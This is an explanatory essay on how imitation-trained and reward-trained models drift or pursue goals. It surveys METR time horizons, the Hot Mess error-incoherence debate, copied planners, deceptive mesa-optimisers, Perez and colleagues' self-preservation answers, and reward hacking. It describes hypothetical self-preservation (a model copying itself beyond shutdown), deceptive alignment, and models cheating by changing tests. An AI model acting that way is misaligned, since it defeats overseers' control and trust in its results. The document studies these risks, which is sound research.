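Serval's experiment shows a different way for a mistake to spread. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 short records, one per turn. It had to number each record, copy a code, add two numbers and repeat a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag the duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

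The model numbered the records correctly at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Its errors in spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the most widely separated repeats could occur only late in the task. Its accuracy at addition stayed roughly the same. A single score for the whole task would have hidden these differences.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record. The numbering now went wrong in all 20 runs, while the addition was affected far less, if at all. So a model can go off course because of what other people put in its context, as well as because of what it writes itself.

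In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to one of the model's own answers somewhere after record 100. This is similar to shoving the delivery robot onto a lawn. All the records were still in the context, so a model aiming for the correct count could in principle have recounted them. In all 20 runs, the model instead continued from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 records later its count was still exactly 10 too high.

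The model never corrected the count, but it made no new mistakes in the numbering. Each later step would have been correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure of turns, because the model kept adding 1. This resembles the clone that alternates between writing 0 and 1 and stays out of step after one slip.

When a reminder of the true number came before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 cases. So the model could use the correct number but did not check for it without a reminder. Software that tracks progress might therefore compensate for the model's drift, as the controllers in Cai and colleagues' experiments did for agents that lost count of what they had found. But Serval tested a small model with thinking off, and a stronger model might well have detected the jump.

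### How long a task current agents can finish

Running sums and ledgers make it easy to see where a model makes a mistake, but people want agents to do longer and less repetitive work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a *time horizon* to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may take much less time.

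Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimates rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

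METR added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, and the original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, a 12-hour time horizon in February would have grown to about 57 hours by November. That estimate extrapolates from an uncertain starting point, but agents that can do a programmer's day of work are now common.

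The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

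These results limit how much we can rely on drift to keep AI systems safe. Suppose a 12-hour task involves one important step per minute, or 720 steps. If a model never corrected its mistakes, it would need to get each step right more than 99.9% of the time to succeed in half its attempts. A less accurate model could succeed as often only if it often corrected its mistakes. Either way, a model that finishes such a task has kept its work on course for a long time, which is much of what a long plan to gain power would require.

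The agents that do this were not trained by imitation alone. Progress has been fastest where a program can check the result, which is also where developers can most easily train on outcomes. In METR's update, models did worse on less clearly defined work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Long time horizons in programming may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same models would stay on course when nobody can define success in advance.

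### Measuring whether failures repeat

Success rates do not show how attempts fail. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a physicist turned AI researcher, wrote about how AI systems fail in a 2023 essay on what he called the hot mess theory of AI misalignment. Many arguments about AI risk depend on the assumption that a very intelligent system would coherently pursue a goal. He suspected that smarter systems tend to be less coherent, like people whose many abilities and interests get in each other's way.

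The evidence came from a small survey. Four people listed a total of 60 animals, famous humans, institutions and machine learning models. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, without knowing what the survey was for. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the coherence question mixed having a single fixed goal with not undermining oneself. One reader later pointed out that a thermostat is more coherent than Google by the first standard, which may mean only that Google has more complicated aims.

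Hägele and colleagues replaced these opinions with measurements in the *Hot Mess* paper. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
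|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and 120 equally often | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 90 and 110 equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Error incoherence describes the composition of the error, not its size. If a model answered 99 and 101 equally often, its error would be a hundredth of the error in the last row, but its error incoherence would still be 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, all recent in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. In SWE-bench, the models had to fix real software problems, and hidden programs called unit tests checked their fixes. The models also answered safety questions, including how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts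 at each task. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to one question about disconnection on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because it was one of the most variable.

The firmest result was that error incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions, in every task and for every model. Harder questions could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much more scattered. The researchers found a similar pattern when they split attempts at the same software task by number of actions.

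Model size predicted error incoherence less well than reasoning length did, and its effect was inconsistent. On MMLU questions that needed little reasoning, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less scattered than those of smaller ones. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, bias and variance both shrank as the models grew, but bias shrank faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Gemma 3 showed the same reversal on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not. Among small models that imitated a mathematical optimiser, the larger ones' errors were also more scattered.

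Averaging E independent attempts, each with variance V, reduces the variance to V/E and leaves the bias unchanged. If an error has equal parts of bias² and variance, averaging four attempts lowers its error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and average several attempts.

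### What the measure leaves out

On a single unit test, which a program either passes or fails, error incoherence equals the model's pass rate. If the model passes the test in a share y of its attempts, its error is 1 − y, its bias² is (1 − y)² and its variance is y(1 − y), so dividing the variance by the error gives y. For a task with several tests, error incoherence is the chance that, if we pick one failure at random, the model passes that same test on another attempt.

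This explains RobertM's complaint in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias term of 0.000001. A model that passed a test 99.9% of the time would have almost exactly those figures, and an error incoherence of 0.999, so a highly reliable model could be scored as extremely incoherent. RobertM doubts that such a score is a good reason to think the model won't coherently pursue its own goals.

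One of the *Hot Mess* researchers replied that incoherence between attempts would be reassuring, because any wrong goal would be less likely to persist across attempts. That would make it harder for many copies of a model to work together toward it. It would not prevent harm within one attempt. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of attempts at a safety test and, in the other 5%, skilfully copies itself to a server where nobody can switch it off. Its error incoherence would be 0.95, even though every failure would be a competent effort to preserve itself.

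Consistent errors can be misleading too. A model that never learned a chemistry fact may give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as pure bias even though the model has no wrong aim. RobertM similarly argues that, among the models that imitated an optimiser, the smaller ones had more bias because they could not follow the optimiser for long, not because they were pursuing something else. A model might also break a program in a different way on each of 30 attempts but fail the same unit test every time. Its errors on that test would count as pure bias, because the test result shows only that the program failed.

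People also disagree about why longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers. A commenter on RobertM's critique thought the basic finding was obvious, because people and models both make more random mistakes on harder tasks, and saw no reason for deliberate misbehaviour to increase with difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same question removes much of the effect of difficulty. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes an explanation that would still apply. A short argument may make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long argument can reach almost any of them. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model was answering it.

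Another result from Hägele and colleagues suggests that length itself does not cause the scattered errors. When they let models reason more, accuracy improved, and errors became slightly less scattered for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Only attempts that happened to run long had much more scattered errors. A likely explanation is that a model sometimes gets stuck or confused, which makes it both reason for longer and reach an unpredictable result. Either way, long attempts are still a useful warning sign for deciding when to trust a model, even if shortening them would not help.

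Variation in a system's behaviour can be useful. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random, and a commenter noted that randomness is often optimal in competitive situations. A measure that counts variation as incoherence may underrate a system that varies its behaviour for good reasons.

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The same researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for the paper's measure, and distinguished it from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other. The latest version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had only "incoherence", and the team revised its blog post to make the narrower meaning clear.

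A second reply defended the substance, arguing that simple measurements of how errors change with scale are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, and that AI companies work to reduce total error without much changing its split between bias and variance. It also said that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce the wrong result. RobertM had earlier told another commenter that such a model might look friendly, with only scattered errors, while people were measuring it. A benchmark of science questions cannot settle this disagreement, because it gives a deceptive model no reason to reveal itself.

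### What these experiments can tell us about drift

A model that fails differently on each attempt may still have been steering toward something within each one, so scattered failures do not establish drift. Hägele and colleagues' scores come from final answers and unit tests, which do not show whether the model would have found another way to its result if someone had blocked the first. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a post that followed the dispute, groups scattered failures with drift as a kind of flakiness in current systems, especially when they use tools over long chains of steps, but it makes no claim about agency or deception.

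Self-conditioning could be one cause of the scatter. If a chance slip makes further slips more likely, two attempts that begin almost identically can end very differently. Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes the scatter, but they note that variation usually builds up over a long attempt unless something corrects it. But self-conditioning between turns is probably not the whole explanation, because Hägele and colleagues' main experiments used reasoning models, and Sinha and colleagues' thinking models were unaffected by wrong answers from earlier turns. Within a single stretch of reasoning, one mistake might still lead to others, and the running-sum experiment did not rule this out.

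There is therefore fairly good evidence, for models that answer immediately, for the drift argument's first premise, that imitators' errors carry them into unfamiliar situations. These models' own errors make further errors more likely, and Serval's model never returned to the correct count without help. But developers had trained even these models to follow instructions, so they were not base models.

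Error incoherence is much weaker evidence that imitation and reward training lead to different kinds of failure. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini all owe much of their reasoning ability to reinforcement learning, yet their errors still became more scattered as their attempts grew longer. If scatter is a sign of drift, then reward training did not remove drift from these models. Researchers could test whether reward makes a difference by giving a base model and a version of it trained on outcomes the same long task, disturbing both partway through, and seeing which one recovers.

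## Imitators of goal-directed agents

If the demonstrators pursue outcomes, an accurate imitator has to reproduce at least some of that goal-directed behaviour. For example, a driver who finds a street closed takes another route, and a good copy of that driver should do the same. This is the most direct challenge to the drift argument's second premise, that nothing in imitation training directs a system's behaviour towards an outcome in unfamiliar states.

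### A planner copied slightly wrong

David Krueger set out the challenge in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* in 2019. Human decisions come partly from planning. If developers train a flexible model to copy those decisions, and the model is biased toward simple explanations, it should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, including the planning. But the approximation probably won't be exact, so the system may plan competently toward something slightly different from what the human wanted, and have the usual reasons to gather resources and avoid interference.

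Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead, or whose wants have an upper limit. A model might learn the planning and miss the limit. Suppose delivery drivers often pass a locked courtyard. Getting a key from the building's manager would take 60 minutes and save 5 minutes on every later trip. A driver who makes six such trips in a shift and cares only about today's deliveries would save at most 30 minutes, so he doesn't get the key. A clone that planned like the driver but without the time limit would count all future trips, and 12 of them would make up the 60 minutes. The clone would get the key on the first morning, although no driver had demonstrated this. Power, like the key, often requires a sacrifice now and brings benefits later, so an agent with a longer horizon has more reason to seek it.

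Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters, for three reasons. People may know things that the model can't observe, so the best way to predict their decisions may look quite different from planning. The copying errors may also be harmless. A clone that planned nine hours ahead instead of eight would still leave the key alone. Finally, developers could restrict training to models that can't easily represent planning, though such models would presumably be worse at predicting people who plan.

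### What the recordings can rule out

Cohen and Hutter reply that a wrong planner would fit the data worse than a right one. They consider a more extreme version of the argument, in which a learner that prefers simplicity settles on "do this as well as possible" because it is a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". Taken literally, "as well as possible" would mean controlling everything that might interfere with the task, since that is the best way to make sure of almost anything.

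They answer that the learner has to explain all its data, and no human has ever pursued a goal that way. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper is good. A model could represent people as human in most situations and as perfect optimisers in a few, but this would be an oddly complicated explanation of the data. Nobody could assemble a training set of perfect decisions either, because people can't reliably recognise them.

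This is convincing against the perfect optimiser. Krueger's own example is harder to dismiss, because a missing time limit is one small change that applies everywhere, rather than many separate exceptions. Cohen and Hutter argue that training scores an explanation on its own fit to the data, with no credit for being close to a better one, so an advanced learner one small correction away from a better explanation will probably make that correction. That seems right, provided some of the data show the difference between the two explanations.

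A little evidence can be enough to reverse the learner's initial preference between the two planners. Suppose the planner without a time limit is simpler, so the learner initially assigns it 32 times the probability of the planner with one. Suppose also that when a driver could get the key, the limited planner gives driving on a probability of 95% and the unlimited planner gives it 5%. Each time a driver passes up the key, the odds in favour of the limited planner are multiplied by 19. Two such cases multiply them by 361, which outweighs the initial factor of 32. But if no recording shows a driver with the chance to get a key, both planners predict the recordings equally well, and the odds stay at 32 to 1 in favour of the unlimited planner.

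Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore depends on how well the data covers the situations an imitator will face. Coverage is better for a language model than for the delivery robot, because human writing describes many people who settle for good enough, go home, retire or lose interest. But it offers the least evidence about what people do when they have options that hardly anyone has had.

Rare evidence may also have too little influence on training. If one token in a million reveals the human limit, and the unlimited planner's penalty on that token is higher by ln 19, or about 2.9, its average penalty is higher by only 0.0000029. An ideal learner would still correct this. But a real network has limited weights and training time, and training would reduce its many larger errors first. Cohen and Hutter's claim is about advanced imitators, and it could be true of them without being true of some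 of the systems that developers build before then.

### A reasoner inside the predictor

According to some arguments, the danger comes from one component of the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher well known for his pessimism about AI, wrote in 2023 that a system able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must be able to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the worry is that the component that does this reasoning will conclude that controlling people is the best means to its ends, and act on that conclusion.

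Their first reply is that predicting people requires human reasoning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, not a search through every possible means. Their second is that a reasoning component needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to have computers manufactured and the actions are keystrokes, it might produce a list of keystrokes that would send emails and pay suppliers from a bank account. But the list is only data in memory and has no effect until something types the keys. To act by itself, the component would have to plan over what it writes into memory, and the imitator doesn't need to set it that problem to predict humans.

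This is a good answer to the fear that a component will break out, but it is less relevant when developers let the imitator's output control a computer, as they do with agents. If the model predicts that a person would now send the first email in a plan, it sends the email, reads the reply, and predicts what the person would do next. It carries out the plan without any hijacking, because that is what the person would do. The danger depends mostly on whom the model is imitating and what that person wants.

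In a related argument from 2008, Yudkowsky said that good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions must aim at accuracy, which extra resources would improve. Cohen and Hutter point out that accuracy in one prediction is a very short-term goal. They also argue that the simplest model such a component could learn is that its choices affect a single calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. A model that connected its choices to the outside world would be more complicated, and nothing the component had observed would support that model over the simpler one.

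In the most elaborate scenario, a component with its own goals works out that it is in training, imitates people well so that training leaves it alone, and pursues its goals once the system is in use. Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility of such deception in 2019, with examples drawn from reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter doubt that it carries over to imitation. They argue that the component would have to think of itself as living in a world that continues after the next update to the weights, and imitation training gives it little reason to. During training, it would also only approve the output of the part of the network that predicts people. Something simpler could do that, so training would tend to replace the component or put its weights to better use. They are less sure of this last point, because it depends on how the network is built and on whether the component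 shares weights with the part that predicts people.

A system trained purely by imitation therefore seems unlikely to contain a hidden component that schemes toward its own goals. A more ordinary possibility is that the system copies the goal-directed behavior of the agents it imitates, which doesn't require such a component.

### Predicting people without being like them

Much of Cohen and Hutter's case depends on imitators staying close to human behaviour. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a language model's training task can require more than human ability. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Someone who wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a model that has read only 8,633 must factor it to predict the rest of the line. With large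 enough primes, no human could do this.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, and to predict it, a model might need to understand the science better than the writer did before running it. A person may also spend an hour on a few lines that the model has to predict immediately, token by token.

Yudkowsky argues that an actress who knew someone extremely well could predict and perform that person's mistakes without being error-prone herself. A model whose text contains human mistakes may therefore not have human limits. He concludes that it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking as humans do, because they are trained on a different and harder task.

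Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that this argument draws a conclusion about the model from a fact about its task. One commenter noted that even if the task has no upper limit, we can't infer much from that about what a particular model will learn. Similarly, a student doesn't become a great physicist just because the exam includes questions that only a great physicist could answer.

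Byrnes answers a different part of the essay in a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*. An actress expects her character to say certain things, and separately decides, for her own reasons, whether to say them. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky wrongly assumes that language models work the same way, because pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, with no later stage where a private motive could come in. Byrnes does not think that trained models are just like people, since later training changes them and they sometimes generalise in ways no human would.

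The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Yudkowsky is mostly right that the prediction task doesn't limit a predictor's ability, and Byrnes has a good reason to doubt that the predictor uses that ability to pursue a hidden goal. A model that could beat any human at chess should still play badly when it continues a bad player's game, because bad moves are the best prediction. Its extra skill would show only if the text implied a stronger player, or if later training led the model to use it.

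Neither position settles Krueger's problem. Even if a prediction turns directly into behaviour, the network still has to compute the prediction. If it does so with a planning process that lacks some human limit, the error will appear in what it writes.

### Stories about AIs that take control

A language model could also copy an agent that never existed. In a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, an AI system comes to expect that it is the kind of AI that takes over the world, and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter treat the story as an argument about imitators, in which a model mistakes its own recent output for the beginning of a story about a superintelligence and takes control by continuing the story as it expects such stories to go. They note that Branwen thought this scenario was worth discussing but not likely.

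They reply first that people wrote the training text, so the hypothesis that a person is writing will explain it better than the hypothesis that a superintelligence is acting. A model would normally adopt the second hypothesis only if someone deliberately led it to, as with ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator instructed it to destroy humanity. Their second reply is that human authors don't know how to take over the world. They can write that a character seized every computer on Earth, but they can't write working instructions for doing it. If someone wrote such a story and connected the character's actions to the internet, nothing much would happen, and the same would be true of a model that faithfully imitated that author.

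The second reply is better, and it holds up against Yudkowsky's point about ability, because a very good predictor of a novelist would also predict the novelist's ignorance. The reply applies to world takeover but not to smaller harms. Many people know how to guess a weak password or copy files to another server, and their knowledge is in the training text, so a character in a story about an escaping AI could use it.

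The first reply is less convincing now. People wrote most pretraining text, but when someone uses a chatbot, the instructions usually state, correctly, that the model is an AI. The model then has to continue the text of an AI system, and one of its sources for how such systems behave is what people have written about them.

Early experiments suggest that models did pick up such patterns from text. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to generate 154 sets of test questions. In an example given by Hubinger, who worked on the study, a company wants to overhaul a slow AI system, which could lose its memories as a result, and the model must say whether it feels fine about the plan. Models that had only been pretrained tended to choose answers that fit instrumental goals such as self-preservation, and this tendency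 was stronger in larger models. Perez and colleagues inferred that the models had learned this reasoning from human writing.

Training on human feedback made several of these answers more extreme, including those expressing a wish to avoid shutdown, while the pretrained models stayed closer to chance. Reward therefore seems to have strengthened a tendency that the models had learned by imitation. But these were multiple-choice answers from models with at most 52 billion weights, and stating a preference against shutdown is very different from resisting it. The largest model trained on feedback also claimed that it could use the internet and see images, which it could not. It repeated what an AI might say about itself but got these basic facts about its own situation wrong, which fits a copied character better than a system pursuing its own interests.

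### Training networks to copy an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues tested the copying of pursuit directly, with about the simplest goal-directed demonstrator possible. It was a short program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the bowl's shape. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so the steepest way down often did not point at the bottom. At each step, the program moved a distance of 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction.

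The researchers recorded 20,000 of these descents, each 4,096 steps long. They wrote every position and step as a string of digits and signs, and trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict the next symbol. This is behaviour cloning, since no network was rewarded for reaching the bottom. Each network then made its own 2,048-step descents from 4,096 starting points, with each predicted step determining its next position.

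The smaller networks followed the program's path for a while, then lost it and stalled. Larger ones followed it for longer, and the largest matched it almost perfectly in the example plotted. A network that learned only to copy steps could therefore head for the same point from thousands of different places, which makes it an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

The main result is that as the networks grew, the bias in their remaining errors fell much faster than the variance. For example, if the lowest point is at 0, a small network that ends its descents at 4 and 6 misses by 5 on average, so its squared bias is 25 and its variance is 1. A larger network that ends at −0.9 and 0.9 has a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 0.81. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

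This result is mildly reassuring about Krueger's argument, because the copied optimisers failed more by being unreliable than by heading for a different point. But Krueger's example is worrying because two objectives are equally plausible, and the experiment didn't test that condition, since every recorded descent ended at the same lowest point. A fairer test would train the network on recordings that fit two different goals and then put it where the goals conflict, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

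"Variance" also has an unusual meaning here, because the scatter came from differences between starting points rather than from chance. The networks always chose the most probable symbol, so a network that started twice from the same place would have made the same descent. A network that reliably stalls in one place when it starts on the left and in another when it starts on the right is predictable, even though its average error is small.

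The networks' pursuit was also narrow. They received positions and steps but no description of the bowl, so if someone had moved the lowest point, they would have kept stepping toward the old one. They had learned which way to step from each position, which does not require searching for new ways to reach a goal.

The researchers give a general reason to expect drift rather than the pursuit of goals. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a system's state could change over time optimise one fixed objective, so making a network behave like that should take considerable effort. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them accepted that almost every interesting property is just as rare. Writing grammatical English, for example, is rare among possible behaviours, yet pretraining produces it easily. Rarity alone is therefore weak evidence against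 copied planning if the demonstrations are full of planning.

### Cloned players and cloned models

Chess is a good place to look for imitators that have learned to pursue a goal, because the goal is clear and a game soon reaches positions that no one has recorded. A clone that had only memorised positions would run out of familiar ones within a couple of dozen moves, whereas one that had learned to look for threats and replies could still play on. Its skill might be uneven, though. Strong players usually resign when their position is hopeless, so their games seldom show how to deliver checkmate. A clone of such players could skilfully win a queen and then move its pieces around without getting closer to checkmate.

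A clone can also play better than the people it copies. Suppose many players each find the best move in some position 60% of the time, and their mistakes are spread over several other moves. A clone that picks moves with the same frequencies will also be wrong 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most probable move will be right every time. Choosing this way removes the players' individual mistakes and keeps their shared aim of winning. Changing how a trained model chooses among its predictions can thus make it more effective than any demonstrator, with no reward or further training.

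The demonstrator can also be a model that was trained on reward, as when developers fine-tune small models on the written reasoning of a large one. Cohen and Hutter's argument is much less reassuring here, because it relies on facts about people. A perfect copy of a reward-trained model would inherit whatever that model had learned, good or bad. The agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level learned to do so from reward, and a clone trained on recordings of them would do the same without receiving any reward.

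Even filtering the examples can make matters worse. Suppose a teacher model cheats on 5% of programming tasks, for example by changing the tests, and that its cheating always passes the automatic check while its honest attempts pass half the time. A developer who keeps only the successful transcripts keeps all of the cheating and half of the honest attempts, so about 9.5% of the student's training data shows cheating. A student trained purely by imitation on this data learns to cheat nearly twice as often as its teacher.

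Transcripts of this kind may also teach a student to pursue goals better than recordings of human drivers do. Drivers' recordings mostly show trips on which nothing went wrong, whereas a reasoning model's transcripts often show a failed attempt, a written explanation of the failure, and a different attempt. The student therefore sees many examples of keeping a goal while changing the means, which is what the closed-sidewalk test measures. As with a clone that has seen recorded detours, a fair test would have to block every method that appears in the transcripts.

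### Pursuit within a role and across roles

A language model that continues a chess game as White tries to beat Black. Given the same game as Black, it tries to beat White. In either role it could pass every test for pursuing a goal, making a new plan whenever the opponent blocks an old one. But it doesn't pursue the same outcome in both games. A model with the goal of making White win would play badly as Black.

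Most of the goal pursuit that an imitator copies should be of the first kind. People's aims differ and conflict, so a model that predicts all of them does best if it can take up each aim when the context calls for it and drop it afterwards. An assistant that had copied its user's goals like this would change its goal when the user did, and would have no reason to protect the old one. The disconnection question that Claude Sonnet 4 answered inconsistently came from the collection that Perez and colleagues began. If the model had a settled wish to keep running, that wish did not appear consistently even when the same question was repeated.

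Krueger's mistaken planner would be an awkward exception. A network probably doesn't learn to plan separately for every character, since a shared process would use less of its capacity. If that process lacked the human time limit, White, Black, the assistant and the thief would all plan too far ahead. They would still have different goals, but each would value money, access and freedom from interference more than the person it imitates would. A tester could check for this by giving a model many unrelated roles and seeing whether it overvalues these things in all of them.

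Developers can also make one role nearly permanent. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares the patterns inside a model to traders who bet on its next output. Training the model to be a helpful assistant bankrupts the traders who bet on other characters, which would explain why models get worse at creative writing during this training. If only the traders who bet on the assistant remain, the assistant's aims will appear in almost every conversation, whether or not the underlying predictor has any. Developers intend this, and it's an advantage if the aims are good. But if the assistant has picked up a bad aim, changing the prompt may no longer remove it.

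A character can outlast its context in a simpler way when an agent keeps notes. For example, a model playing a devoted fundraiser might write "keep control of the donor list" in a file that the next session begins by reading. The new session has no memory of the old one, but the most likely continuation of a fundraiser's notes is more fundraising. The goal then persists through the text, even if nothing in the weights would sustain it.

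## Imitators that are then trained on outcomes

After training a model to imitate, developers usually train it further with rewards for results, which could change how it fails in two ways. It might learn to recover from its mistakes and so drift less, and it might learn to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

### A robot arm and a moving target

Experiments with robot arms test fairly directly whether outcome rewards restore the ability to recover from mistakes. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs an arm's next movement. OpenVLA had already learned from a large collection of robot demonstrations. Its new task, in a simulator, was to pick up an object from a table and put it on a plate.

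One version was a clone trained on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program. Its success rate levelled off at about that number, even when the researchers supplied 64,000, so it was not short of examples. The other version started from only 140 demonstrations and then practised by itself using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It earned 0.1 points for grasping and holding the right object and 1 point for placing it correctly.

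| Test | Success after demonstrations | Success after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 78% | 94% |
| Unfamiliar table | 72% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar object | 45% | 71% |
| Object and plate in unfamiliar positions | 57% | 81% |
| Arm in an unfamiliar starting pose | 34% | 80% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 29% | 75% |

Under training conditions, the PPO version succeeded 94% of the time and the clone 78%, so some of PPO's lead in the other tests is just greater skill, although Liu and colleagues call the two comparable. Dividing each version's score by its score under training conditions adjusts for this. On an unfamiliar table, the clone kept 92% of its original success rate and the PPO version 90%. When the object moved, the clone kept 37% and the PPO version 79%. Reward training greatly improved how well the model handled a disturbance but made little difference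 in a new scene.

At the fifth step of each attempt, the simulator moved the object to a random new place on the table, much as the delivery customer walks to a bench across the park. An arm that continued along its original path would close its gripper on nothing, while one that was pursuing the object would change direction. The test is fair because the camera shows the object's new position at every step. In the examples that Liu and colleagues examined, the clone carried on despite being in the wrong place, whereas the PPO version corrected itself and could also try again after a failed grasp.

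This is good evidence that the PPO version was pursuing the object. It is weaker evidence that this version could find a new method, because the arm still reached and grasped as usual. Nothing in the test blocked the usual method the way builders blocked the delivery robot's sidewalk.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the PPO version did better because of the reward or because of the practice. During training, it moved through more of the workspace and held its gripper at more angles than the planner did, so it had practiced from many more awkward positions. A fairer comparison would be with a clone trained with DAgger on the planner's corrections. If that clone coped equally well with the moved object, practice from awkward positions would be enough, even without a reward. All the tests were in simulation, on one kind of task, with demonstrations from a program that rarely had anything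 to recover from.

The clone sometimes got stuck rather than wandering aimlessly. In one example it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. Early clones also tended to freeze, like the simulated cars with the inertia problem, because the planner's recordings contained idle moments. Removing the recorded actions with almost no movement, about a third of the total, greatly reduced the freezing.

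Some recovery may come from a reward that is still based on imitation. In *VLA-RFT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) first trained a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after a given series of movements. Their cloned policy then proposed several series of movements from the same starting point, and the world model predicted the resulting images. The closer these images were to those from a successful demonstration, the higher the reward. After fewer than 400 updates on top of its earlier imitation training, the policy outperformed a clone trained for 150,000 updates. It also coped better with disturbances and retried after failures.

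This reward depends on where the robot's movements lead, so it isn't consequence-blind. But a robot that reached the right result by a new route would score badly, because its camera images wouldn't match the recording. Li and colleagues' method therefore teaches something closer to returning to a familiar path than to pursuing an outcome. Developers may be able to train recovery without rewarding the outcome itself.

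### Learning what the grader wants

Developers hope outcome rewards will teach a system to recover toward its assigned goal, as a delivery robot does when it takes a side street around a closed sidewalk. But suppose the delivery company awards the robot its point whenever a doorstep camera detects a meal bag. A robot that works out how deliveries are scored and holds an empty bag in front of the camera is seeking the reward rather than trying to deliver the meal.

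Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The grader can be a program that checks answers, a model that scores them or a monitor that watches the finished system. The video-game agents that ran past the coin were not reward-seekers in this sense, since they could run to the right without representing any grader.

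*Reward hacking* is also different from reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post about the same study, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped. It could do this out of habit, without considering what the grader will reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker might behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

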